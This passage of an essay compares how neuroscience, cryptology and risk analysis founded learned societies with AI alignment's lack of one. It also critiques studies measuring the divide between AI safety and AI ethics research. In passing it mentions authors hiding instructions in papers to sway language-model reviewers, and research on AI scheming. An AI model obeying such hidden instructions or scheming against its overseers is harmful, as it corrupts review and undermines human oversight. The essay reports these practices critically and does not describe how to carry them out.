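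The Society for Neuroscience had 500 members by December 1969. Its first annual meeting, in Washington in October 1971, drew nearly 1,400 people. According to the society's timeline, membership reached 7,097 in 1980, and it is now in the tens of thousands. The founders put meetings and a newsletter before a journal, and the *Journal of Neuroscience* did not appear until 1981. At first the society relied on grants. In its first year it collected $8,470 in dues and received $20,000 from the National Academy of Sciences, and the Sloan Foundation helped the year after. By 1975 it no longer needed grants, according to its *Fostering a New Interdisciplinary Approach to Problems of Brain and Behavior, 1970-1974*. IASEAI's dependence on donors after two years is therefore not unusual for a new association, though its grants are much larger, even allowing for inflation.

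Parts of neuroscience had good paradigms long before 1969. Santiago Ramón y Cajal had shown by the 1890s that the nervous system consists of separate cells, and Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley had explained mathematically how a nerve cell fires. But a psychologist who studied memory in rats did not take either as a model for her work. The new society's members shared a subject and a belief that they could learn from one another. Biochemistry, which Kuhn had treated as an exception because it grew from mature specialties, is a closer parallel to neuroscience than electricity is.

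The members did not have a settled disciplinary identity either, so the society was not a result of one. The Society for Neuroscience's *Disciplinary Consolidation, the Mid-1970s to the Early 1980s* describes the field as still developing its identity in 1975. In 1978, nine years after the founding, participants in a planning conference could not say how many neuroscientists there were, partly because nobody had clearly defined "neuroscience".

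Neuroscience is also the best case for the view that founding a society helps create a discipline. The society's officers recommended subjects for students to take before graduate study, produced a directory of training programmes and arranged for leaders to come from both biology and the study of behaviour. At the annual meeting, young scientists learned what counted as neuroscience and met possible employers. The case fits Frickel and Gross's propositions well. The movement had people of high standing, since ten of the first twelve presidents had been associates of Schmitt's programme, and by the first annual meeting 27 local chapters were bringing members and recruits together.

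However, official histories tend to credit their own institutions, and some of the figures do not support the society's claim. Its history links its efforts to the budget of the main federal institute for neurological research, which rose from $97 million in 1970 to nearly $242 million in 1980. But consumer prices more than doubled in that decade, so the real increase was less than a fifth. Marshall and a colleague also counted doctoral theses on neuroscience. The annual number grew faster before the society was founded, by about 22 per cent a year from 50 in 1960 to 301 in 1969, than afterwards, when it grew by about 8 per cent a year from 334 in 1970 to 521 in 1976.

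The society probably did not cause the slowdown, since small fields can grow quickly and American science in general had less money in the 1970s. A field can also become more of a discipline while it grows more slowly, if its members come to agree on what they are doing. The society most likely helped with that, but it is impossible to say how much.

### How long each field waited

The time between the start of a field and the founding of its society depends heavily on what counts as the start. The table gives two reasonable start dates for each field. The earlier date marks Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of secrecy systems for cryptology, and the institute that Louis Flexner founded at the University of Pennsylvania for neuroscience. The later date for risk analysis marks a conference at Asilomar, California, that brought many of its disciplines together.

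| Field and society | Later start | Lag in years | Earlier start | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptology, 1982 | Public-key cryptography, 1976 | 6 | Shannon's theory, 1949 | 33 |
| Risk analysis, 1980 | Asilomar conference, 1975 | 5 | Starr's paper, 1969 | 11 |
| Neuroscience, 1969 | Schmitt's programme, 1962 | 7 | Flexner's institute, 1953 | 16 |
| Alignment, none by December 2026 | *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | 10 so far | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about 2000 | 26 so far |

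Alignment researchers have already waited somewhat longer than any of the others did if the later starting dates are used, but 26 years is well within the range if the earlier ones are. Counting from Bostrom's 2003 paper would give 23 years. If IASEAI counts as alignment's society, the wait ended in 2024, 8 years after *Concrete Problems* or about 24 after the institute. Dating neuroscience from Cajal's work in the late 1880s would give that field a lag of some 80 years.

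It seems fairest to date each field from the work that gave its researchers a technical programme. Diffie and Hellman's paper came 6 years before cryptology's society was founded, and Starr's came 11 years before risk analysis's. Neuroscience has no single such paper, but the closest equivalent, Schmitt's programme, came 7 years before its society. By this measure, alignment's 10 years without a society since *Concrete Problems* are not unusual.

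These comparisons can't show when alignment ought to have a society. The table covers only three fields, all included because they founded one. It omits fields whose researchers never got round to founding a society or never wanted one, and including them would make long waits look more normal.

### Which reading survives

Of the three readings, the view that a society is a result holds up best, though it results from a community rather than a discipline. In each case, researchers already knew one another through conferences, committees or correspondence, and had a practical problem that existing bodies did not solve. Cryptologists had too many uncoordinated meetings, risk analysts had nowhere to publish, and neuroscientists were scattered across departments with nobody to represent them. Only the cryptologists clearly shared a paradigm, and even they founded their association mainly to coordinate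 their meetings.

Founding a society may help a field develop an identity, as it probably did for neuroscience, but risk analysts did many of the same things with less success. This may be because neuroscientists all study the nervous system, while risk analysts study almost anything that can go wrong, so they had less in common for a society to build on. If so, what a society could do for alignment depends on how much alignment researchers already have in common.

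A society is good evidence that a research community exists, but a community can form before it has a society. In the decade before neuroscience had one, the field had hundreds of active researchers and its number of doctoral theses grew sixfold. Alignment's lack of a society is therefore no reason to deny that it is a discipline or is becoming one. It does suggest either that alignment researchers have no pressing problem that a society would solve, or that something has kept them from founding one.

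## Why alignment researchers have not formed a society

At least seven things could explain why alignment researchers have no society. These explanations predict different behaviour, so the organisations that the researchers did found help show which explanations are more likely.

### The nearest things to a society

As of 6 December 2026, alignment appears to have no learned society in any country. A small society, or one that works in a language other than English, could easily have gone unnoticed, but one that ran the field's main meeting or represented the field would be hard to miss.

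Several groups have members of some kind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety community* explains how professors and other researchers can apply to join a network for work on "AI existential safety". Holders of the institute's fellowships become members automatically. The institute is a donor, and it decides who belongs to the network. CAISH's *Membership Application* describes a local group in Cambridge, England, that is more like a club. Its members read papers with visiting researchers, can apply for office space and get priority for a winter workshop. *Public call for interest in mathematical alignment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, asked interested people at all levels of seniority to join a private contact list. Its organisers hoped to promote conferences and find people to invite.

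Someone may well have informally proposed a full society, but if so, nothing visible came of it. The proposals that produced results were for a website, a conference and a journal.

The Alignment Journal is the newest of these. In ILIAD (2025), the organisers of a conference on conceptual and mathematical alignment research complained that there was "nothing like an academic journal on alignment." One of the organisers, Jess Riedel, announced the journal with Dan MacKinlay early in 2026, and it was open for submissions by 22 October (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, *The Alignment Journal*). Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions and approve and remove senior editors. Two managing editors run the operation, and seven senior researchers advise. The published structure gives authors and reviewers no vote, although the founders expect to adopt a formal system of governance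 later and want the journal to belong to the field. The journal meets the purpose test for a learned society but fails the tests on membership and election.

### Too few people, until recently

A society needs enough people to fund and run it. When the AI Alignment Forum opened in October 2018, its founders estimated that 50 to 100 people worked in the field. The median society in Late and colleagues' survey had 200 members, so an alignment society that enrolled everyone in the field in 2018 would have been at most half that size.

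The field is far bigger now. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort the papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety research made up 0.5 per cent of 6,946 papers in 2020 and 6.4 per cent of 20,160 in 2025. In numbers, that is a rise from about 35 papers to about 1,290, or roughly 37-fold, while the total almost tripled. (Rounding in the published shares means that the true factor could be anywhere from about 33 to 42.)

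Silva's category also includes interpretability, misuse and catastrophic risk, so it overstates the amount of alignment research. But even if only a fifth of the 2025 papers were about alignment, and each supplied one member, the society would have about 260 members, nearly as many as the Society for Risk Analysis had when its journal first came out.

The field's size therefore cannot explain why it has no society today, unless it grew too recently for researchers to have formed one. That is possible, because about 59 per cent of the 2,182 safety papers in the six years Silva covers came out in 2025. Many of their authors are presumably new to the subject, and newcomers rarely found societies. If this is the whole explanation, a society should appear within a few years even if nothing else changes.

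Small numbers matter more in the part of the field that the ILIAD conference covers. About 120 people attended the first conference in 2024, and its organisers expected only about 25 submissions for the second volume of proceedings. A society for this work alone would be feasible but tiny.

### No paradigm

The AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* (2021) calls the field "pre-paradigmatic" and offers newcomers four introductions to different ways of thinking about alignment. Their subjects are agents that are part of the world they reason about, using AI to help people supervise stronger AI, inferring what people value, and the basic case for worrying about AI more capable than people. Readers later complained that the list was out of date and had nothing on interpretability, which had become one of the most popular subjects.

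Risk analysts and neuroscientists founded societies without waiting for a paradigm, so the lack of a paradigm does not by itself explain why alignment researchers have no society. A weaker version of the argument is more plausible, which is that people who disagree about what good work looks like may not want to belong to the same society or let it judge them.

Alignment researchers disagree about what work belongs in their field and what to call it. The Alignment Journal's editors want papers to make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark." They will reject a report of what someone found inside a model, without sending it to reviewers, if it makes no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They will do the same with tests of a model's capabilities that do not advance theory. Much of the alignment research at AI companies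 would probably not meet these rules. When the journal's founders announced their plans on LessWrong, one reader objected that their scope was closer to "theoretical AI safety". The reader was working on systems that might be safe without sharing human values, because they do not pursue goals without limit.

Disagreement is probably not the main obstacle, since it would likely have led to failed attempts at a society or rival societies for different schools, and there is no sign of either. A society also doesn't have to judge anyone's work. AAAI admits anyone with an interest in AI, including people who have thought one another's methods hopeless for decades.

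### Other organisations do the work

The founders of the AI Alignment Forum wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but they thought an online forum could review work faster and more thoroughly.

Members of the forum post and comment directly. Everything they write also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can respond, and members can promote good LessWrong posts to the forum. Since August 2021, outsiders have also been able to submit posts for review. By about then, several hundred researchers had contributed some 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments.

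Membership of the forum is much harder to get than membership of AAAI. Working on alignment professionally is not enough, and administrators usually offer membership only after several existing members are excited by someone's work. The forum had between 50 and 100 members in 2018 and reported the same range in 2021. An independent board, with representatives of the main alignment organisations, oversees major decisions, but nothing suggests that members elect it. In practice, membership means being allowed to publish without review and to select other people's posts.

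A talk by Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic shows how well the informal arrangements can work. In November 2025 he published an essay on how human-like an AI's motives need to be for it to be safe. He presented it at a workshop that the non-profit FAR.AI held in San Diego, and at greater length at Constellation, a centre for AI safety researchers in Berkeley (Carlsmith, 2025, *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*). The video, slides and transcript were online by 17 December, so the argument reached two expert audiences and the public in five weeks without the involvement of a journal or society.

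Training programmes such as MATS and ARENA bring in newcomers, so most of what a society typically does already has someone doing it:

| Work that societies often do | Who does it for alignment |
|---|---|
| Reviewing and publishing research | AI Alignment Forum, machine learning conferences, Alignment Journal |
| Holding meetings | ILIAD, FAR.AI's workshops, machine learning conferences |
| Training newcomers | MATS, ARENA, universities |
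| Recognising merit | Forum votes and membership, conference prizes, donors' fellowships |
| Speaking for researchers | Nobody with a mandate |

If substitutes explain why there is no society, researchers should build something new where the substitutes work badly, as they did with peer review. In April 2026 the Alignment Journal's founders reviewed the existing places to publish and found fault with all of them. They said traditional journals were slow and often lacked expertise in the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences favoured short-term gains in capability and rushed their reviewers. Workshops were expensive to attend, filtered papers poorly and gave authors no formal publication to put on a CV. Online, a few popular posts got close scrutiny and the rest got little. Like the forum's founders, they set up an organisation for one particular job. A society would have made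 sense if they had wanted several of these jobs done together, or the job in the last row of the table.

### Donors pay, so nobody needs dues

Alignment research receives very large sums by the standards of a learned society. Murfet, head of research at the alignment group Timaeus and a senior editor of the journal, helped announce a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving to Resolution, a non-profit that uses automation heavily in its alignment research. At its 2024 rate, AAAI would need more than 31 years to take in as much. The Alignment Forum's donors included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which later gave to IASEAI.

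A comparison with risk analysis suggests that this money matters. In 1979 risk analysts decided to form a society largely because their planned journal needed an owner. The Alignment Journal's founders solved the same problem without members. The journal's parent organisation is Principles of Intelligence, a non-profit that runs research fellowships. A pooled fund from several donors is paying for the first year, with more support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and in-kind help from the company NTT Research. The founders expect the journal to become an independent non-profit eventually.

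Donors can also fund things that dues could hardly support. The founders thought it reasonable to spend an average of about $3,000 a paper on reviewers, which is what 22 members of AAAI pay in dues each year. Under one scheme they considered, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with bonuses for speed and for writing a public summary. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, submitted two weeks early with the summary, would earn $1,500.

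Donor funding removes only one reason to recruit members, and the Society for Neuroscience and IASEAI both recruited members while relying on grants. Any large donor to alignment research could pay for a society if asked. Donor funding therefore explains the lack of a society only if researchers are also content to leave decisions to the people who run and fund alignment organisations.

Some researchers are unhappy with how the field's priorities are set. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (working out how a network computes its answers) "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics who study language models, explained the subject's appeal in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant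 recipients. There is free pizza." An elected body would give researchers another way to argue about priorities, but it would have much less money than Anthropic or the grantmakers to back its conclusions.

### No time to build institutions

Many safety researchers expect AI to match or exceed people within a few years, and a society may take longer than that to become useful. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years in the rest of the world. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects such AI in two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." A researcher who considers writing papers a waste of time would probably see even less value in drafting a society's bylaws.

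ILIAD shows how much time even a modest institution can take. Its organisers asked each person who had submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random, so reviewers often had to judge work outside their expertise. The first volume contained nine papers and came out more than eight months after the conference. The organisers called this delay "silly", and doubly so if little time is left.

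They nevertheless started a second volume, and Riedel later helped found a journal. People with short timelines also built the forum and the training programmes. Their urgency seems to have affected how they designed these institutions more than whether they built them. For example, the journal's proposed bonus would give reviewers $100 for each week they finish ahead of a four-week deadline.

Founding a society is also quicker than people tend to think. The cryptologists and the risk analysts each did it in less than a year. Building a discipline takes years, so a researcher who expects powerful AI by 2029 can reasonably ignore that benefit of a society. But she should care more about having a body that can tell governments now what alignment researchers think, because she expects the important decisions to come soon.

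### Companies control what their staff publish

Many alignment researchers work for AI companies, and a society might get little from members who cannot speak freely. Transformer reports that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what staff could publish and post around 2022, as they turned research into products. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. Most of the comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. He said the process affects which projects people take on, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper that may never appear. A former researcher at the company said OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for discussion of the downsides.

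These accounts are about papers and do not show that companies discourage staff from joining or running outside bodies. There is some evidence that companies allow it. Benjamin Van Roy, who leads a team at Google DeepMind and teaches at Stanford, is a senior editor of the Alignment Journal. Its advisers include Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist on OpenAI's safety team. Most of the committee that founded the cryptologists' association also worked outside universities.

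Company control could even be a reason to found a society, because staff might want an outside body to defend their right to publish. Such a body would be partly a professional association. Company control seems more likely to limit what an alignment society could say, especially about its members' employers, than to have prevented one from forming.

### Older societies already make room

The call for papers for AAAI's 2026 alignment track, quoted in *Alignment* on the linguistics blog Language Log, included the question of how to model diverse human preferences and align systems with them. It is unclear how many papers the track accepted, so it is hard to say how much of the field AAAI has absorbed.

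Two ethics conferences have grown with the field. By Silva's count, the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society accepted 68 papers in 2020 and 238 in 2025, and ACM's own conference on fairness, accountability and transparency accepted 70 and 206 in the same years. IEEE, the engineers' society, runs SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. All three accept some alignment research, but it is not their main subject.

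ACM is also starting TRUST, a conference for people who work on trustworthy and responsible AI and computing, which will take place in Washington and online from 7 to 9 March 2027. ACM's *Call for Papers* lists six research areas, from the formal verification of AI systems to smart grids. The topics under them do not include alignment, though one of the conference's 30 tracks for emerging subjects may cover it. Authors whose institutions have no publishing agreement with ACM pay $500 per paper if they are members and $750 if they are not. Established societies can attract members with discounts like this, but the Alignment Journal plans to charge authors nothing, so it has no discount to offer.

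Older societies do not seem to meet the need, since alignment researchers still complain about places to publish. The journal's founders wrote in April 2026 that alignment did not have a good home at other conferences. Neuroscientists could also join existing physiological and psychological societies, but they founded their own anyway.

The explanation fits researchers who run experiments on current models better than those who work on concepts and proofs. The experimenters, who are the larger group, have little need for a society because they can publish at NeurIPS, ICML or AAAI, and the growth in Silva's figures suggests that they do. Those who work on concepts and proofs have more trouble publishing and might need a society, but they are a small group. Most of the founders of ILIAD and the journal came from this group.

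### Ranking the explanations

Alignment researchers set up a forum when there were at most about a hundred of them. They set up a conference and a journal while they still disagreed about what counts as good work and many of them expected powerful AI within a few years. Small numbers, the lack of a paradigm and a shortage of time therefore did not stop them from building institutions, though these factors may help explain why they have not formed a society.

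From strongest to weakest, the explanations probably rank as follows:

1. Other organisations do the work. This best fits what researchers did each time they noticed a gap.
2. Donors pay. This explains why the substitutes have no dues-paying members, which the first explanation leaves open.
3. The field was too small. This was probably decisive until about 2020 and has lost most of its force since.
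4. Older societies and conferences make room. This holds for experimental work but not for theory.
5. Researchers expect powerful AI soon. This makes the slower benefits of a society less attractive.
6. There is no paradigm. The weaker version, about standards of good work, may discourage some people from joining forces.
7. Companies control publication. This would restrict a society more than it would prevent one.

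The top two reasons are hard to separate because donors paid for most of the substitutes. The order of the fourth, fifth and sixth is little better than a guess. The Alignment Journal may soon provide a test of the ranking. When it becomes independent, its founders could let authors and reviewers elect the editors, which would give the field an electorate and the beginnings of a society. If the founders do this even though they have secure funding, donor money matters less than the ranking implies.

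### Whether alignment is better off without a society

The main arguments for doing without a society are that researchers can share work faster informally and that formal peer review has faults. In computer science, reviewers work unpaid on dense papers, and so many have passed the job to ChatGPT that ICML added a statement to its ethics page condemning the practice. ICML also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews from language models. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, told Transformer that by the time a conference meets, people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter. Established researchers can also use a society's journal to protect their own ideas. The Alignment Journal's founders listed a "status-chasing bottleneck" among the ways their project could do harm.

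Alignment already has gatekeepers. Anyone can join AAAI, while the Alignment Forum turns away people who do alignment research for a living. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows than to assess a stranger. That is understandable in a small team, but a whole field that works this way will miss good people who live far from other researchers.

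In 2023, David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, wrote about why safety researchers outside universities don't publish at the usual machine learning venues. They tend to tell him that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they are too busy and nobody wants to. Only the last reason has much to do with speed. The first is a poor reason because people who don't share a researcher's assumptions are the most likely to find a mistake, and practice would fix the second. None of the three is an argument that outside review makes research worse. Krueger's list is informal and doesn't show how common each reason is.

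Ahmed and colleagues' study of the field's culture suggests what researchers lose without such readers. According to Silva, they describe an insular community with its own terms and sources, and warn that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it. Silva is a critic who argues that AI safety neglects harm to Black people, but ILIAD's organisers, who work inside the field, report similar complaints from academics. These academics say that alignment researchers reinvent known methods, neglect earlier literature and avoid the best criticism. The organisers found "substantial truth" in many of these complaints, and in many that alignment researchers make about academics.

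A 2025 paper that Transformer quotes compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, when hopeful researchers read too much into the signs that apes made. A small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers on scheming, and most of these authors already believed that very powerful AI is near. They may be right, but this makes it more important that someone who disagrees checks their work.

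Forming a society would not guarantee that check, since its members could be the same people. A journal can provide it without having members if it finds reviewers from other fields. The Alignment Journal posts papers online while they are under review, lets any researcher volunteer to review them, and publishes each accepted paper with a reviewer's summary that includes the paper's weaknesses. In October 2026 its website showed four papers under review, with three of their nine reviewer places filled. It is much too early to say whether this will work.

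The argument about public trust is harder to assess. Transformer cites a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest, and suggests that safety researchers gave up some of this inherited trust when they left academic institutions. That is plausible, but the survey was about scientists in general. Most people have probably never heard of a learned society, and their trust in scientists may come more from doctors and universities.

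Not having a society was probably a net advantage while everyone in the field could follow one website, but it has become more of a disadvantage as the field has grown and governments have started to regulate AI. A minister who wants to know what alignment researchers think can ask a company, a non-profit that depends on a few donors, or IASEAI, which has positions of its own. A society could survey its members and publish the results, including how many disagreed.

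## How separate AI safety and AI ethics research are

IASEAI brings together two communities that, by most accounts, have little to do with each other. Two studies have tried to measure the separation. Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers with whom. Silva, with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, looked at what the papers are about. Both studies found a clear divide. It is probably real but narrower than the best-known figures suggest, and nobody can measure it precisely while researchers disagree about what counts as safety.

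### Sorting papers by their vocabulary

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 conference papers and kept the 11,831 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, which they drew from surveys of the two fields. They tested the keywords on 225 papers that they had sorted by hand. The safety list matched 91 per cent of the safety papers and the ethics list matched 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41 and 56 per cent. They therefore asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether each paper's main topic was safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

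Roytburg and Miller then score each remaining paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number it matched from both lists. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. They call a paper pure safety if it scores 1, pure ethics if it scores 0, and mixed if it falls in between. They combine the scores of an author's papers to label the author in the same way.

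The score measures vocabulary, which is only a rough guide to subject. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a paper on fairness in hiring can count as mixed because its abstract mentions testing a method. A safety paper can also count as mixed because the ethics list includes "copyright" and "transparency".

The keyword lists appear only in the appendix to Roytburg and Miller's December 2025 preprint. The version they published in the IASEAI proceedings in July 2026 omits the appendix and adds a link to the data. The main figures are identical in both, but the proceedings version is the one to cite.

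### Who writes with whom

In a co-authorship network, every author is a point, and two authors share a tie if they have written a paper together. Homophily is the share of ties that join members of the same group:

homophily = (safety–safety ties + ethics–ethics ties) / all ties

Roytburg and Miller left out authors with only one paper, which reduced the network from 20,690 people to 4,564. Homophily in the smaller network was 83.1 per cent. They also built a network of papers, linking papers that had an author in common, and homophily there was 71.2 per cent.

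A few people who publish in both fields can account for the lower figure. Someone with five safety papers and five ethics papers creates 25 ties between papers on different subjects and only 20 between papers on the same subject. Ties between papers can therefore make the two fields look more connected than their researchers are.

To test whether their result could be due to chance, Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with 2,000 artificial ones. In 1,000 of these, they kept every tie but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the other 1,000, they kept each author's number of ties but changed who was tied to whom. In both comparisons, the probability of getting such high homophily by chance was well below 1 per cent.

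### How half the authors can be mixed

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between authors who are "exclusively focused" on one field or the other. That can't be right if, as they also report, 51.0 per cent of the 4,564 authors are mixed, 27.0 per cent are pure safety and 22.0 per cent are pure ethics.

The 83.1 per cent homophily figure must include mixed authors. A pure safety author has only papers that score 1, and a pure ethics author has only papers that score 0. The two cannot have written a paper together, because it would need both scores. A network of only pure authors would therefore have 100 per cent homophily by definition.

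The figures for each group show how. Of the ties that involve a safety author, 73.5 per cent are with another safety author, and the equivalent for ethics is 68.2 per cent. Suppose that every tie is safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics, with no separate category for mixed authors. Then for each safety–ethics tie there are 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 safety–safety ties and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 ethics–ethics ties, and homophily is

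(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1 per cent

This matches the published figure exactly, so Roytburg and Miller must have put every mixed author on one side, presumably the side the author's score leaned towards. The 83.1 per cent is therefore the share of ties that connect people who lean the same way, many of whom have done some work on both subjects.

The share of ties between people on the same side is still far above chance. It would be about 51 per cent if the same authors had the same number of ties but chose their partners at random.

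An author also needs only one mixed paper, or one paper of each pure kind, to count as mixed, so people who publish more are more likely to qualify. Only 9 per cent of authors with a single paper are mixed, compared with 51 per cent of those with two or more. Mixed papers cannot easily explain the whole difference. They make up 9.5 per cent of the total, so an author who wrote them at that rate, and otherwise stayed in one field, would need about seven papers to have an even chance of being mixed. Most authors probably have fewer, so many of the mixed authors must have published separate papers in both fields, at least as the keywords divide them.

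The comparison with chance probably makes the divide look wider than it is. When two people write a paper together, it counts towards both their scores and moves them in the same direction. Suppose everyone writes three papers and tosses a coin each time to choose between safety and ethics. Two people who share one of their three papers will lean the same way 62.5 per cent of the time, although nobody prefers either subject. The figure is higher if they share more papers. Neither artificial network, as Roytburg and Miller describe them, corrects for this. A better test would shuffle the papers' labels and recalculate the authors' scores. Homophily would probably still exceed chance, but by less than the gap between 51 and 83 per cent.

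### Bridges and distances

According to the abstract, 5 per cent of papers are responsible for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the safety and ethics groups, but the results are for authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors, about 230 people, lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the two groups.

Roytburg and Miller take this as a sign that the link between the fields is fragile. But with shuffled labels the figure is 86.4 per cent. In most co-authorship networks, short paths between any two groups run through the people with the most co-authors, so nearly all of this concentration has nothing to do with safety and ethics. Their numbers also do not support their claim that removing the best-connected authors makes connections collapse much faster than in the artificial networks. After they removed 100 authors, the share of paths through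 the top 5 per cent fell by 6.3 percentage points in the real network and by 8.9 points with shuffled labels. The preprint's abstract stressed how much segregation grows when a few authors or papers disappear, but the abstract in the proceedings omits that sentence.

Distances in the network suggest a milder separation. The appendix to the preprint gives the share of pairs of authors who can reach each other through a limited number of ties:

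| Number of ties | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Up to 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Up to 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

If the labels were shuffled, 21.5 per cent of mixed pairs would be within five ties, so the actual 16.9 per cent indicates some separation. But an ethics author is slightly more likely to be within five ties of a given safety author than of a given fellow ethics author. Ethics researchers are evidently loosely connected to everybody, including one another, rather than a tight group that keeps outsiders away. Within seven ties, the difference between same-side and mixed pairs is no longer statistically significant.

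The network leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much alignment work appears. Including them would probably raise homophily, because people who publish mainly on the AI Alignment Forum seem unlikely to have many co-authors in ethics. But the choice of papers can affect such maps in ways that are hard to predict. *What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post by a group of social science PhD students, maps the co-authors of 200 safety papers that the students picked by hand from reading lists, forums and searches. More than 95 per cent of the 1,815 authors belong to a single connected network. The students warned that the network's shape depends on which papers they include, and one reader replied that training programmes such as MATS had contributed to hundreds of papers, many of them probably missing from the list.

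### What the papers are about

Silva and Oduro studied the divide by looking at what papers are about, because co-authorship cannot show whether two groups study the same things separately. They collected 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used language models to read the titles and abstracts. They avoided keywords because "alignment" can mean lining up two images, and "bias" can be a purely statistical term.

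A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek first put each paper into one of four classes:

- ethics, meaning research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups
- safety, meaning work to align very capable systems, understand how they work, and stop people from misusing them or losing control of them, with catastrophes as the extreme case
- reliability, which includes the robustness of narrower systems and explanations of what they do
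- general machine learning

The model classified doubtful cases as ethics or safety, which produced 8,374 candidates. A newer version of the model then assessed how central ethics or safety was to each paper and removed those that raised it only as a side note. That left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

Silva and Oduro had Gemma 4, a model from another family, repeat the work on samples. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98 per cent of the time, and on whether an abstract mentioned social harm 85 per cent of the time. One of the researchers reviewed 131 disagreements and agreed with the study's label in 96. Decisions to remove a paper as a side note are the least reliable, because the models agreed on them only moderately more often than chance.

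The resulting groups differ a good deal in what they mention and in the evidence they use:

| What the paper does | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Uses automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Examines the inside of a model | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Studies people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draws on systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

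The most striking contrast is in mentions of harm, which Silva and Oduro counted in 246 safety papers and 3,286 ethics papers. Their rules account for part of the difference. They do not count an abstract as mentioning harm if it refers only to catastrophic risk or to "harmful content" in general, so a safety paper whose abstract warned only of an engineered pandemic would be among the 89 per cent counted as not mentioning harm. Ethics papers are classified as such because they deal with harm to people, so most would be expected to mention it.

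The rows on evidence depend less on definitions. They show that safety researchers rarely study people or systems in use, which supports the common complaint that safety research is about models and not their effects. But more than two-thirds of the ethics papers use automated metrics too, and only about a tenth study people, so much of AI ethics at these conferences is also a branch of machine learning.

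The two kinds of paper also appear at many of the same conferences. The general conferences on machine learning and language processing published 97.1 per cent of the safety papers and 65.8 per cent of the ethics papers. But only 63 safety papers in six years appeared at the three ethics conferences in the sample.

### Race and the definition of safety

Besides measuring the gap, Silva and Oduro build an argument on the work of the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who holds that modern Western thought mistakes one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, for humanity as a whole. They argue that whoever defines AI safety decides whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias. They point to AI companies' safety frameworks, which commit the companies to act on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most of these frameworks have no threshold for racial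 discrimination, though those of NVIDIA and Cohere cover some of it.

They predicted that research on race would not spread to the conferences where safety research was growing, that safety researchers would rely on measurements of models rather than evidence from people, and that authors would describe racial harm as a matter of bias even where a safety measure had caused it. They also said what would count against each prediction.

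All three predictions held. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, 252 are in the ethics class, and only 3 describe the harm in safety terms. The three ethics conferences published 55 per cent of the race-focused papers but only 2.5 per cent of all papers in the study. The best evidence for the argument comes from papers on toxic-language filters and alignment training. These papers found that such measures can harm groups such as speakers of African American English, but still presented the problem as one of ethics.

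Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their rules classify social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem, which partly explains why so few safety papers mention race. Their count of the words authors use for racial harm does not depend on that rule, and it convincingly shows that authors overwhelmingly treat racial harm as a subject for ethics.

The counts are much weaker evidence of why the fields are separate. Silva and Oduro attribute the pattern to a view of humanity that leaves Black people out, and cite Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the ideas behind the safety movement to eugenics. A simpler explanation is division of labour, since researchers who wanted to study racial harm already had a field with its own conferences before safety research expanded. Few of the safety papers are about the catastrophes that supposedly displace racism.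 Only 28, or 1.3 per cent, cover controlling untrusted models, scheming, tests of dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Another 72 per cent cover interpretability, attacks on models or alignment training, so most of these researchers are not choosing future disasters over present injustice.

The division does harm under either explanation. A safety researcher who never reads the ethics papers may build another filter that flags Black users' ordinary speech as abuse.

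### Shared problems

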